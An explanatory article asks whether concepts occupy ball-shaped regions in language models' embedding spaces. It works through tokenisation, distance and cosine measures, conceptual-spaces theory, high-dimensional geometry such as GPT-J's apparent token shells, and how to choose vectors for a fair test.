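# Do concepts occupy spherical regions in a language model's embedding space?

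## The conjecture, and what an embedding space is

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It represents each word or part of a word as a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Just as two numbers can give the position of a point on a map, a vector gives the position of a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. This space is called the model's embedding space. Words with related meanings tend to be close together in it, with the names of colours in one part and the names of countries in another.

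The conjecture is that the points for one concept, such as birds or colours, fill a roughly ball-shaped region, and that a researcher could find its centre and radius. The centre and radius would then describe where the concept is. The idea that concepts are regions is older than today's language models and comes from psychology, philosophy and linguistics as much as from computer science.

### One word's path through a model

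Before a language model processes the sentence "On the marsh we saw a crane", a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. A token is a unit of text with its own entry in the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several, and "crane" and "Crane" can be separate entries. Vocabulary size varies between models. *Aligned at the Start* (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024) lists 30,000 tokens for Albert, 32,000 for T5 and 128,256 for Llama 3.

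The model then looks up the token in its embedding matrix, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes as a simple look-up table that maps a token's index number to a vector. The table has one row for each token and one column for each dimension. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, or nearly 39 million numbers, all learned during training. The row for "crane" is its token embedding. This row is the same in every sentence, whether "crane" means the bird or the machine, and it holds no information about the word's position in the sentence.

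The layers, the successive stages of calculation that follow, add context. Each layer takes the current vector for "crane", combines it with information from the vectors of other tokens, and produces a new vector, called the hidden state. In a model that writes text from left to right, only earlier tokens contribute. After some layers, the hidden state for "crane" in the marsh sentence differs from the one in "On the building site we saw a crane", although both started from the same row of the table.

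At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next word. It does this with another set of vectors, the unembedding vectors, one for each token. A token's score is the dot product of the last hidden state and the token's unembedding vector, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A higher score makes the token more likely. So "crane" also has an unembedding vector, which the model uses to score it as the next word. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, while many later models keep two.

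A single word therefore has several positions: its token embedding, its unembedding vector, and many hidden states, one for each occurrence at each layer. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) took a sample of 500 words and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the hidden states from ten occurrences of each word. The radius grew with the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training text. However, each of these balls contains uses of only one word, while the conjecture is about a ball that contains many different words.

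Older research used yet another kind of vector, produced by programs such as word2vec and GloVe. These programs also give each word one fixed point, but they compute it separately, not as part of a language model. Khatir and colleagues stress this difference because a finding about GloVe may not apply to the token embeddings of Llama 3.

### Distance, angle and centre

All the measurements that a test of the conjecture needs work in two dimensions just as they do in 768. Suppose that a very small model had two-dimensional vectors, with these invented values:

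| Word | Vector | Length | Distance from "robin" | Cosine similarity with "robin" | Distance from the bird centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sparrow | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 1 |
| eagle | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 2.24 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| nest | (5, 4) | 6.40 | 2 | 0.97 | 1 |
| chair | (4, −3) | 5 | 7.07 | 0 | 7 |

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For "robin" that is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The Euclidean distance between two points is the straight-line distance between them, which equals the length of the difference between their vectors. "Robin" minus "sparrow" is (−1, 1), which has length √2, or about 1.41.

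Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For "robin" and "sparrow", the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbors differently. "Sparrow" is closer to "robin" than "eagle" is by Euclidean distance, but "eagle" is closer by cosine similarity because its vector, though longer, points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "robin".

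The centroid of a set of vectors is their mean, found by averaging each column. The centroid of the three birds, "robin", "sparrow" and "eagle", is (4, 4). A ball consists of all the points within some radius of a centre, and its surface is a sphere. The smallest ball centred at (4, 4) that contains all three birds has a radius of 1.41.

### Four separate claims

"Birds occupy a spherical region" can mean at least four things. Each can be true while the next is false, but people often cite evidence for one as evidence for the whole conjecture.

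Closeness is the claim that the members of a category lie nearer to each other than to other words. In the table, the three birds are on average about 2 units apart, while "chair" is at least 6 units from each of them. This claim has the most support of the four. Khatir and colleagues found groups of personal names, places and numbers in the token embeddings of Albert, T5 and Llama 3, and a 2023 clustering of GPT-J's tokens also produced groups with recognisable themes. But words can be close without having the same meaning. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) notes the well-known puzzle that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have high cosine similarity and fall into the same cluster. Both words are about temperature and appear in much the same sentences.

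Enclosure is stricter. It requires a single centre and radius that include every member of the category and exclude everything else, even among words that weren't used to choose them. Suppose "wren" lies at (4, 5), 1 unit from the centroid. The ball fitted to the other three birds correctly includes "wren", but it also includes "nest", which is equally near the centroid and is not a bird. Closeness therefore holds for birds against most other words, but enclosure fails.

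A ball can also enclose a category that is not ball-shaped. Suppose five birds lay in a row at (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 4), (5, 4) and (6, 4). A ball of radius 2 around (4, 4) would contain them all, and if it contained no other words, enclosure would be true. But the birds would form a line, and most of the ball would be empty. Roundness is the further claim that the members spread equally in all directions from the centre. Without roundness, the ball's radius shows only how far the category extends in the direction where it stretches furthest.

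The last claim, interior meaning, is that the model treats every point inside the ball as an instance of the concept. Nearly all of these points belong to no token, because a vocabulary is finite. If an experimenter replaced the token embedding for "robin" with an unused point from the middle of the bird region, the model would continue as if the text had mentioned a bird. Testing this requires putting such a point into the model and examining the output, because measuring where the tokens lie can't settle it. Interior meaning also doesn't depend on roundness, since a long, thin region could have the same property.

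### Concepts as regions before language models

The best-known theory of this kind is in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), a book by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue, size or temperature. Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* describes the general scheme, in which points represent objects, regions represent concepts, and similarity decreases with distance. Gärdenfors adds the condition that a natural property is a convex region of some domain. A domain is a group of dimensions that belong together, like the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour.

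A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, unlike a crescent. The condition is plausible for colours, because any shade between two yellows is also a yellow. It also has a philosophical purpose, which is to separate the categories that people generalise from, such as green, from contrived ones such as "grue", which in one version covers things that are green before a certain date and blue after it.

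Every ball is convex, but so are a cube, a needle and everything on one side of a flat wall, so convexity is a much weaker condition than being a ball. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* also considers two even weaker conditions. A region can be connected, which means all in one piece, or star-shaped, which means that a straight line from some central point to any other point stays inside the region. In Gärdenfors's theory, a concept can have a prototype, or best example, as its centre, and a new object can then be assigned to the concept with the nearest prototype. With Euclidean distance, this rule always produces convex regions, but their borders are flat walls halfway between neighbouring prototypes, so the regions are cells rather than balls. Some concepts have no centre, such as "hot", which covers everything above some temperature.

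Gärdenfors's later work moves further from any single shape. In *What are natural concepts?* (2019), Douven and Gärdenfors argue that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. Recent research on neural networks also uses the idea of convexity. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies it to a vision model, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model's concepts as convex regions whose boundaries are set by attributes.

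A theory about perceived qualities may not apply to word vectors. *Supporting inferences in semantic space*, by the linguist Katrin Erk (2009), explains that each point in the yellow region of a conceptual space is a possible hue, but in a space built from text, "yellow" is itself a point that mixes uses as different as yellow doors and the yellow pages. The argument from shades of yellow therefore does not transfer. Whether a point halfway between "robin" and "eagle" means anything is an open question that depends on the particular space, so whether the points inside a region have meaning needs to be tested separately.

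Erk nevertheless thought that regions were useful, and built some in *Representing words as regions in vector space* (2009). Words near a given point have similar meanings, and Erk wanted to know how far out the similarity extends. The vectors had 500 dimensions and came from counts of the contexts in which words occur in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Erk centred each verb's region on the verb's overall vector. Each use of the verb also had its own vector, which in the most successful version was the average of the verb's vector and its direct object's vector. Erk then trained a statistical model on uses of that verb and of other verbs to estimate how far a point could be from the centre along each dimension and still be inside the region.

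The test used 120 verbs, each with a single dictionary sense. The task was to recognise uses absent from the training data, among 6,339 true cases and nearly 1.4 million false ones. Of the uses that the regions accepted, 99.6% were correct (the precision), and they accepted 91.3% of those they should have (the recall). The combined F-score was 95.3, against 1.6 for random guessing. The regions enclosed the verbs' uses impressively well, but two features of the design limit what this implies for the conjecture. Half of every use's vector was the verb's own vector, so the uses were bound to lie fairly near the centre. Each dimension also had its own weight, so a region could extend much further along some dimensions than others and did not have to be round.

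Erk's other experiment comes closer to the conjecture because it tests whether a general word's region contains more specific words. For example, "follow" is a more general verb than "supersede" in WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. If concepts nest as regions, uses of "supersede" should fall inside the region for "follow". But the regions of the general verbs included none of the uses of their more specific verbs, so precision and recall were both zero. When Erk used WordNet to identify the specific verbs and added their uses to the training data for each general verb's region, precision rose to 95.2% and recall to 43.4%. This suggests that a region can represent a general category, but the text alone did not produce such a region.

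The failure is also a practical reason to choose the centre carefully. The point for the word "bird" differs from the centroid of "robin", "sparrow", "eagle" and other bird names, so a ball around one may miss points that a ball around the other contains.

Ten years later, the computer scientist Tiansi Dong, with Bauckhage and other colleagues, built such balls from existing word vectors and a tree of categories. In *Imposing Category Trees Onto Word-Embeddings Using A Geometric Construction* (2019), they turned each word's vector into a ball in a space with more dimensions, then placed and sized the balls to reproduce the tree. Dong's *A Geometric Connectionist Machine for Word-Senses* (2020) gives the rule that one ball lies inside another if and only if the first ball's word sense is a kind of the second's, as a robin is a kind of bird.

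A ball lies inside a larger one when the distance between their centres plus the smaller radius is no more than the larger radius. For example, a ball of radius 1 around (4, 5) is inside a ball of radius 3 around (4, 4), because the centres are 1 apart and 1 + 1 is less than 3. *Ontology-based n-ball Concept Embeddings Informing Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) describes a related method that uses the same inequality as a training target and penalises any ball that extends outside the one that should contain it.

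Dong and colleagues report that their construction reproduces the category tree exactly while preserving the original word vectors well, and that the balls do better than plain word vectors in tests of nearest neighbours. Their method also did well at assigning unknown words to categories. So nested balls are compatible with what word vectors already contain. However, the method constructs the balls deliberately, adding extra dimensions to make room for them, so the result is no evidence for the conjecture that training a language model on text alone produces something like them.

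### What a known region would be good for

If a concept occupied a ball with a known centre and radius, that would help interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. A researcher could list every token inside the ball to see what the model groups together, including words nobody had thought to check. A monitoring program could measure each hidden state's distance from the centre as the model runs and raise an alarm when that distance is less than the radius. To steer the model towards the concept, an operator could move a hidden state into the ball and stop there.

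These uses depend on different parts of the conjecture. Listing neighbours is informative even if only closeness is true. The alarm requires enclosure among hidden states, since otherwise it will go off for unrelated text or miss real cases. Steering requires interior meaning, because the operator will almost always aim at a point that no token occupies.

Most current work on steering assumes instead that a concept is a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual picture, in which the direction encodes the concept and the distance along it encodes the concept's strength. A direction alone has no centre to steer towards and no edge. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) argues that what researchers manipulate when they steer is richer and more structured than stable directions, and asks what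 exactly steering moves.

Some evidence suggests that regions can be useful for steering a model's output towards a concept. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of regions, each with a centroid and its own pattern of spread. To steer a model, they replaced a hidden state with (1 − α) × the old state + α × the centroid, where α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way to the centroid). Another language model then scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. Compared with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a hidden state into a sum of many directions, moving towards centroids roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, though one Llama layer was an exception. Telling the model in the prompt what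 to write about worked better than either method.

The regions in Shafran and colleagues' work are not balls, since each can stretch along ten directions of its own, and a concept often takes up more than one region. They compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. Happiness and surprise, for instance, had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. A single centre and radius might therefore suit a narrow concept like happiness but fit a broad one like emotion poorly.

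## What a ball looks like in thousands of dimensions

In thousands of dimensions, distances, angles and centroids are often very different from what a drawing suggests. mwatkins (2023) ran into this problem in *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about GPT-J, a language model EleutherAI released in 2021. The model's token embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and they seemed to occupy a peculiar ring where two hollow shells crossed. Readers replied that a random cloud of points would look the same.

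Anyone testing whether bird embeddings fill a ball needs to know how random points are distributed in the same space. Otherwise, they could easily mistake a property of the space for a property of the bird embeddings.

### Most of a ball is near its surface

Halving the side length of a square leaves a quarter of its area, and halving the side length of a cube leaves an eighth of its volume, because each dimension contributes a factor of one half. Similarly, if the radius of a ball in d dimensions shrinks to a fraction s of its original length, the ball's volume shrinks to a fraction sᵈ of its original volume.

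| Dimensions | Share of the volume within 99% of the radius | Share within 90% of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 768 (smallest GPT-2) | 0.04% | about 10⁻³⁵ |
| 4,096 (GPT-J) | about 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻¹⁸⁷ |

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, compare this to peeling an orange. In three dimensions, most of the orange is left after peeling, but in thousands of dimensions almost nothing is left, even if the peel is thin. They show that if you remove an outer layer with a thickness of t/d of the radius from a ball in d dimensions, about e⁻ᵗ of the volume is left, where e is about 2.718. With t = 5 and 4,096 dimensions, the layer is only 0.12% of the radius thick but contains more than 99% of the volume.

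Interior meaning is the claim that a model treats every point in a concept's ball as an instance of the concept. Points picked at random from the ball will nearly all lie in its outermost layer, so an experimenter has to choose points near the middle deliberately to test the claim there.

We can't tell where the tokens are from how much volume there is at each distance from the centre. They could in principle cluster around the middle of the space. They usually don't, and angles are a helpful first step in explaining why.

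### Random directions are nearly at right angles

Suppose we fill two vectors with 4,096 numbers each, tossing a coin to choose +1 or −1 for each number. Their dot product is a sum of 4,096 terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about √4,096 = 64 above or below zero. Each vector has a length of exactly 64, so the cosine similarity is typically about 64 / (64 × 64) = 1/64, or 0.016, above or below zero. The angle between the vectors is therefore typically within about one degree of a right angle.

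The typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d, however they are chosen, as long as they favour no part of the space. In three dimensions it is 0.58, so two random arrows can easily point in similar or opposite directions. In 768 dimensions it is 0.036.

Cosines far from zero are extremely rare between random vectors. Hoeffding's inequality, which Bandeira and colleagues prove, limits how likely a sum of independent random terms is to stray far from its average. For the coin-toss vectors, it puts the chance of a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1 at no more than 2.6 in a billion. GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which form about 1.26 billion pairs. If their vectors were random, we would expect at most about three pairs to have a cosine outside that range. A cosine of 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions is therefore strong evidence that two vectors have something in common,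 even though the angle between them is 78 degrees, which looks close to a right angle in a drawing.

Nearly all of the volume of a ball in thousands of dimensions is close to its equator, whichever point on the surface is taken as the north pole, because nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the pole. A bound that Bandeira and colleagues derive implies that, for a ball of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, at most one part in 78 million of the volume is more than 0.1 above or below the equator.

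### One cloud looks like many shells

A Gaussian cloud is a set of random points whose coordinates each follow a bell curve independently. Let σ be the standard deviation of each coordinate, which measures how far it typically is from its average. A point's squared distance from the centre of the cloud is the sum of d squares, one for each coordinate. Each square averages σ², so the sum averages dσ². Some squares are larger than average and others smaller, but with thousands of them the differences largely cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only σ²√(2d).

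Taking the square root gives a distance of about σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2. The standard deviation is therefore about 1/√(2d) of the distance, which is 41% in three dimensions and 1.1% in 4,096. So practically no point lies near the centre, even though zero is the most likely value for every coordinate, because thousands of coordinates would all have to be small at once.

The points also seem to form a shell when distances are measured from a reference point other than the centre of the cloud. Suppose the reference point is a distance a from the centre. The line from the centre to a typical point is almost at right angles to the line from the centre to the reference point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the typical point is therefore about √(a² + dσ²) from the reference point, and this distance again varies little from point to point.

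In a comment on mwatkins's post, leogao demonstrated this with a few lines of code. They created 10,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, then added 3 to every coordinate, which moved the centre of the cloud to 3 × √1,000 = 94.9 from the origin. The points were about √1,000 = 31.6 from their centre and about √(94.9² + 31.6²) = 100 from the origin. Histograms of the two sets of distances seemed to show a small shell and a large one, although there was only one cloud. Another commenter, Carl Feynman, observed that such a cloud lies in infinitely many shells, because the distances can be measured from any point.

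### GPT-J's two shells

GPT-J's token embeddings followed the same pattern. The lengths of the 50,257 embeddings fell in a narrow band around 2. The centroid of the embeddings was 1.718 from the origin, and the tokens were on average 1.003 from the centroid. mwatkins illustrated this with a three-dimensional sketch of two shells. One was centred on the origin, with a radius between 1.95 and 2.05, and the other was centred on the centroid, with a radius between 0.9 and 1.1. The shells intersected in a doughnut-shaped ring, which supposedly contained most of the tokens.

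Pythagoras's theorem predicts the larger shell from the smaller one:

√(1.718² + 1.003²) = √(2.952 + 1.006) = 1.99

It also predicts the shell's thickness. Tokens between 0.9 and 1.1 from the overall centroid should be between 1.94 and 2.04 from the origin, which is very close to the shell in the sketch. The average distance from the origin doesn't depend on the cloud being Gaussian, because for any set of points, the mean squared distance from the origin equals the squared length of the centroid plus the mean squared distance from the centroid.

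The doughnut is misleading for a related reason. In three dimensions, two spheres meet in a circle, which is a tiny part of either. The commenter Oliver Sourbut noted that two spheres in 4,096 dimensions meet in another sphere, with one dimension fewer. Nearly all of the smaller shell is close to its equator, so requiring a token to also be in the larger shell excludes almost nothing. mwatkins accepted the objection and added a note to the post saying that there was nothing particularly special about the origin.

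Random geometry doesn't fully explain the tokens' distances from the centroid. In a Gaussian cloud of this size in 4,096 dimensions, those distances would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, and practically all of them would be between 0.9 and 1.1. In GPT-J, about 500 tokens were farther out, at distances of up to 1.3, and about 1,000 were closer in, at as little as 0.06. Together they are 3% of the vocabulary. mwatkins reports a consensus that many of the extreme cases are tokens that hardly ever appeared in the training text, so training barely moved their vectors from their random starting positions.

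The commenter Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out that the position of the overall centroid also needs an explanation. The mean of 50,257 random vectors of length 2 would have a length of about 2/√50,257, or 0.009, but the centroid's length is 1.718. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, traced a similar shift in other models to Adam, the most widely used training algorithm for language models. At each training step, the vector of the correct next token moves towards the current hidden state and the vectors of all other tokens move away from it. Under plain gradient descent, a simpler algorithm, these movements add up to zero and the centroid stays in place. Adam enlarges the movements of rare tokens, so the sum is no longer zero and the centroid drifts.

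In their models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the centroid's length was 0.40 to 0.82 times the average length of a token's embedding. When they changed Adam to scale every token's movement equally, this ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.14. The ratio for GPT-J is 0.86.

But this may not be the cause in GPT-J, because *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) attributes the drift to the output vectors, which GPT-J keeps in a separate table from its token embeddings. Xiao's programming forum question, *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, suggests another possible cause. Xiao noticed that the embedding layer in GPT-J's original code adds the same extra vector to every token by default, while a widely used version of the model has no such vector. If someone added that vector to the table when converting the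 model, all the tokens would have moved together. The question received no answer, so this remains a guess.

The shift strongly affects cosine similarity. Two unrelated tokens in GPT-J would have a cosine of about 1.718²/1.99² = 0.75 when measured from the origin, because both vectors contain the same large shift, but about 0 when measured from the overall centroid. Both papers by Stollenwerk and colleagues also cite earlier research reporting that token embeddings are nearly isotropic around their own centroid, meaning they spread almost equally in all directions. The overall centroid is therefore the more useful starting point for the calculations that follow.

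A later experiment on GPT-J is a check on the right-angle rule. In *Mapping the semantic void III*, mwatkins added a vector in a random direction to a token embedding, then rescaled the result to be as far from the overall centroid as the original token was. When they repeated this many times with vectors of the same length, the new points were all almost the same distance from the original token. mwatkins found it hard to see why.

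The right-angle rule explains the result. Suppose the token is 1 unit from the overall centroid and the added vector has length m. If the added vector is at right angles to the token's vector from the centroid, their sum has length √(1 + m²) before rescaling. Its cosine with the original vector is 1/√(1 + m²), so the rescaled point is √(2 − 2/√(1 + m²)) from the token. The angles vary slightly around 90 degrees, with a typical cosine of 1/64, and we can use this variation to predict the standard deviation.

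| Length of added vector | Predicted distance | Measured mean distance | Predicted standard deviation | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| 1.6 | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 2.35 | 1.103 | 1.102 | 0.0110 | 0.0111 |
| 3.1 | 1.177 | 1.215 | 0.0114 | 0.0118 |
| 3.85 | 1.224 | 1.250 | 0.0116 | 0.0117 |
| 4.6 | 1.255 | 1.271 | 0.0116 | 0.0118 |

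The predicted distances are all within about 3% of the measured ones, and the standard deviations match even more closely in absolute terms. The calculation uses nothing about GPT-J except its number of dimensions. (What GPT-J makes of such displaced points is a separate matter.)

### Why a small category always fits a sphere

Exactly one circle passes through any three points that are not on a straight line. For the invented vectors "robin" (3, 4), "sparrow" (4, 3) and "eagle" (5, 5), the circle has its centre at about (4.17, 4.17) and a radius of 1.18. But "robin", "eagle" and "chair" also lie on a circle, so the birds' circle is no evidence that they belong together.

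With more dimensions, more points in general position are guaranteed to lie on a common sphere. General position means that no point is in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that passes through the others. In d dimensions, any d + 1 such points lie on exactly one sphere, whose centre has d unknown coordinates. The centre must be as far from the second point as from the first, which gives one linear equation because the squared unknowns cancel. Each further point gives another equation, so d + 1 points give d equations, which have exactly one solution. With fewer points there are fewer equations than unknowns, and infinitely many spheres pass through all of the points.

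Points in general position are also the corners of a simplex, the shape with the fewest possible corners for its number of dimensions, such as a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three. Up to 4,097 tokens can form a simplex and lie on the same sphere in GPT-J, and up to 769 can in the smallest GPT-2. Few categories have that many members, so the names of 50 birds will almost certainly lie on the same sphere, as will 50 tokens chosen at random.

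Randomly chosen tokens form a fairly regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all the same distance apart. Their vectors are all roughly 1.003 long and nearly at right angles to each other, so the tips of any two are about 1.003 × √2 = 1.42 apart. mwatkins measured 10 million pairs of GPT-J's tokens and was surprised by how little the distances varied, writing that there seemed to be "a kind of repulsion" between tokens. Near-right angles would produce such a narrow range without any repulsion. For the same reason, finding that the words in a category form a neat polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, means little without a comparison to random words.

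It can be just as easy to find a ball that contains all of a concept's words and none of the other words in a test. A flat wall can separate any chosen corners of a simplex from the rest, and so can a large enough ball, because a small part of its surface is almost flat. With 50 birds and 500 other words in GPT-J, some ball almost certainly contains all the birds and none of the other words. The same would be true of 50 words picked at random from the 550.

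Bandeira and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a program that learns to tell cars from bicycles using five pictures of each. One measurement, such as the amount of red, probably won't separate them. But as the programmer adds more measurements, and therefore more dimensions, the ten pictures eventually become separable. The resulting rule may still fail badly on new pictures, because it depends on chance features of the first ten.

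Comparing the birds with all 50,257 tokens removes the guarantee, since that is far more than 4,097 points. But it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a researcher picks 50 unrelated tokens, each 1 unit from the overall centroid and at right angles to the others, and uses their mean as the centre of a ball. The squared distance between a token x and a centre c is

(length of x)² + (length of c)² − 2 × (dot product of x and c)

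with all vectors measured from the overall centroid. The mean of the 50 vectors has a squared length of 1/50 = 0.02. Each of the 50 has a dot product of 0.02 with the mean, because it is itself one fiftieth of the mean. Its squared distance from the centre is therefore 1 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.98, and its distance is 0.99. Any other token has a dot product of about 0 with the mean, so its distance is √1.02 = 1.01.

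A gap of 0.02 is about ten times the standard deviation of the distances in each group, which is about 0.002 in 4,096 dimensions. So a ball of radius 1 would usually contain all 50 tokens and exclude nearly all of the others, even though the 50 have nothing in common. But a 51st member of this random set would be 1.01 from the centre, outside the ball. A test must therefore use some members to find the centre and radius and the rest to check them.

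### A category that a ball can separate

A real category should do better on members that were not used to find the centre. To see how much better, suppose again that every token is 1 unit from the overall centroid. Suppose also that any two birds have a cosine similarity of 0.2, that a bird and an unrelated word have a cosine similarity of 0, and that a researcher averages 50 birds to find the centre.

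The squared length of the centre is the average of all 50 × 50 dot products between the birds, including each bird's product with itself. Fifty of these are 1 and the other 2,450 are 0.2, so the average is (50 + 490) / 2,500 = 0.216. An unseen bird has a dot product of 0.2 with each of the 50, and therefore with their mean. An outsider has a dot product of 0. The formula then gives:

- unseen bird: √(1 + 0.216 − 0.4) = √0.816 = 0.90
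- outsider: √(1 + 0.216 − 0) = √1.216 = 1.10

The birds used to find the centre are slightly closer, at 0.89, because each is part of the mean.

| Set of 50 tokens | Members used to find the centre | Unseen members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tokens, cosine 0 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Birds, cosine 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

A ball of radius 1 contains the birds, including those the researcher hadn't used, and excludes the outsiders. To fall inside the ball, an outsider would need a dot product of at least 0.108 with the centre. That is about fifteen times the 0.007 that chance typically produces in 4,096 dimensions, so practically none of 50,000 unrelated words would fall inside by accident.

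Yet the category is almost as wide as the whole vocabulary. Its members are 0.90 from their centre, compared with 1 for all tokens around the overall centroid. Two birds are √1.6 = 1.26 apart, while two unrelated words are 1.41 apart. In two dimensions, circles of these sizes with centres less than half a unit apart would mostly overlap. In thousands of dimensions, distances within each group vary so little that a small but consistent difference is enough to tell the groups apart.

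The ball's centre is closer to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, 0.46 away, than to any bird, the nearest of which is 0.89 away. This makes it hard to think of the centre as a typical bird, although a theory of concepts with prototypes at their centres might predict that it would be one.

Success in this test would support enclosure, but it would not show that a ball is the best description, because it would fit equally well with the view that a concept is a direction with a cut-off point along it. When all tokens are the same distance from the overall centroid, a token is inside the ball exactly when its dot product with the centre is at least 0.108. A flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the centre would select the same tokens.

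Real vocabularies break the assumptions because related words are not at right angles to the birds, which makes it harder to enclose the birds alone. A word such as "nest" would be inside the ball if its average cosine with the 50 birds were above 0.108, even though the birds' average cosine with each other is 0.2. A smaller radius would exclude more of these words, but at 0.90 it would also start to exclude birds.

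Tokens close to the overall centroid cause a different problem. A token only 0.06 from it would be about 0.47 from the centre of the birds, much closer than any bird, and similarly close to the centre of any other category with the same cosines. This fits what mwatkins reports about GPT-J, where a handful of strange tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" were repeatedly the nearest to the centres of many different clusters. A ball of radius 1 would admit most tokens less than about 0.88 from the overall centroid, whatever they meant, so some of GPT-J's roughly 1,000 unusually central tokens would fall inside the balls for birds, colours and countries alike.

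## Choosing which vectors to test and how to measure distance

To test the conjecture on words for real birds, a researcher must first choose which of the model's vectors to use and how to measure the distance between them. Either choice can change which words are neighbours, so a category may pass the test under one choice and fail it under another.

### Input vectors, output vectors or hidden states

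Token embeddings are the simplest vectors to test because the researcher doesn't have to choose a sentence and can compare the whole vocabulary. They are also easy to replace with other points when testing what points inside a region mean.

The main drawback of token embeddings is that a token's nearest neighbours are often other forms of the same word. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) looked up neighbours in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, the five tokens nearest to "run" were all versions of "run" with different capitalisation, spacing or punctuation. For ten test words, including "run" and "nation", about two thirds of the five nearest tokens were variants of this kind.

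Variants of the same word can make a test too easy. If " robin" with a leading space helps to set the centre of the ball and "Robin" is one of the words kept back to check it, "Robin" will probably fall inside because it is the same word. A researcher should therefore keep only one form of each word.

The model uses unembedding vectors to score possible next words. Two words with similar unembedding vectors get similar scores after any text, so a cluster of these vectors corresponds to a group of words that the model tends to predict in the same places.

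Only hidden states can separate "crane" the bird from "crane" the machine, but using them means choosing sentences and a layer. The choice of layer matters even near the start of the model. In a small GPT-2 that Shravan trained, the neighbours of "nation" among the token embeddings included "world", "population" and "regime". After two layers, they included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks".

GPT-2 uses a single table for both input and output, a practice called weight tying. This is less common in larger models. For example, the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have one table, while those with 8 billion or more have two.

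In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that a table shared between input and output resembles an untied model's output table more than its input table. They compared tied and untied models by counting how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours were the same. The shared table of Qwen3-4B had 71% of its neighbours in common with the output table of Qwen3-8B, but only 37% with that model's input table. For two versions of OLMo-1B, the figures were 73% and 50%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, which also differ in other ways, the gap was much smaller, at 41% against 37%.

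*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) had already given a reason to expect a shared table to resemble an output table more than an input table. Each training step adjusts the output vectors of all tokens, but only the input vectors of tokens that occur in that step's text. Lopardo and colleagues found that about 70% of the training signal reaching OLMo-1B's shared table in the first thousand steps came from the output side. If bird names form a ball in GPT-2's shared table, that is therefore mainly evidence about how GPT-2 predicts bird names. The ball may not reappear in the input table of a larger model, since even within Qwen3-8B the input and output tables agree on only 37% of neighbours.

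### Split words and words with several senses

A rare bird name such as "ptarmigan" may have no token of its own. One remedy is to average the vectors of its pieces, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did with hidden states in *All Bark and No Bite*. Averaging token embeddings, however, can make words look related just because they share a piece. If a tokeniser splits "blackbird" and "bluebird" so that both end in "bird", their averages will be close whatever the model has learned about either animal. Shravan left "magnet" and related words out of the two-thirds figure for this reason.

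Language models seem to reassemble split words in their early layers. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call the result an "inner vocabulary" and show that parts of GPT-2's first layer strongly link pieces that belong together, such as "Liber" and "tarian". The hidden state of a word's last piece, taken a few layers in, may therefore represent the whole word. For token embeddings, it is safer to use only single-token words, though this leaves out the rarer birds.

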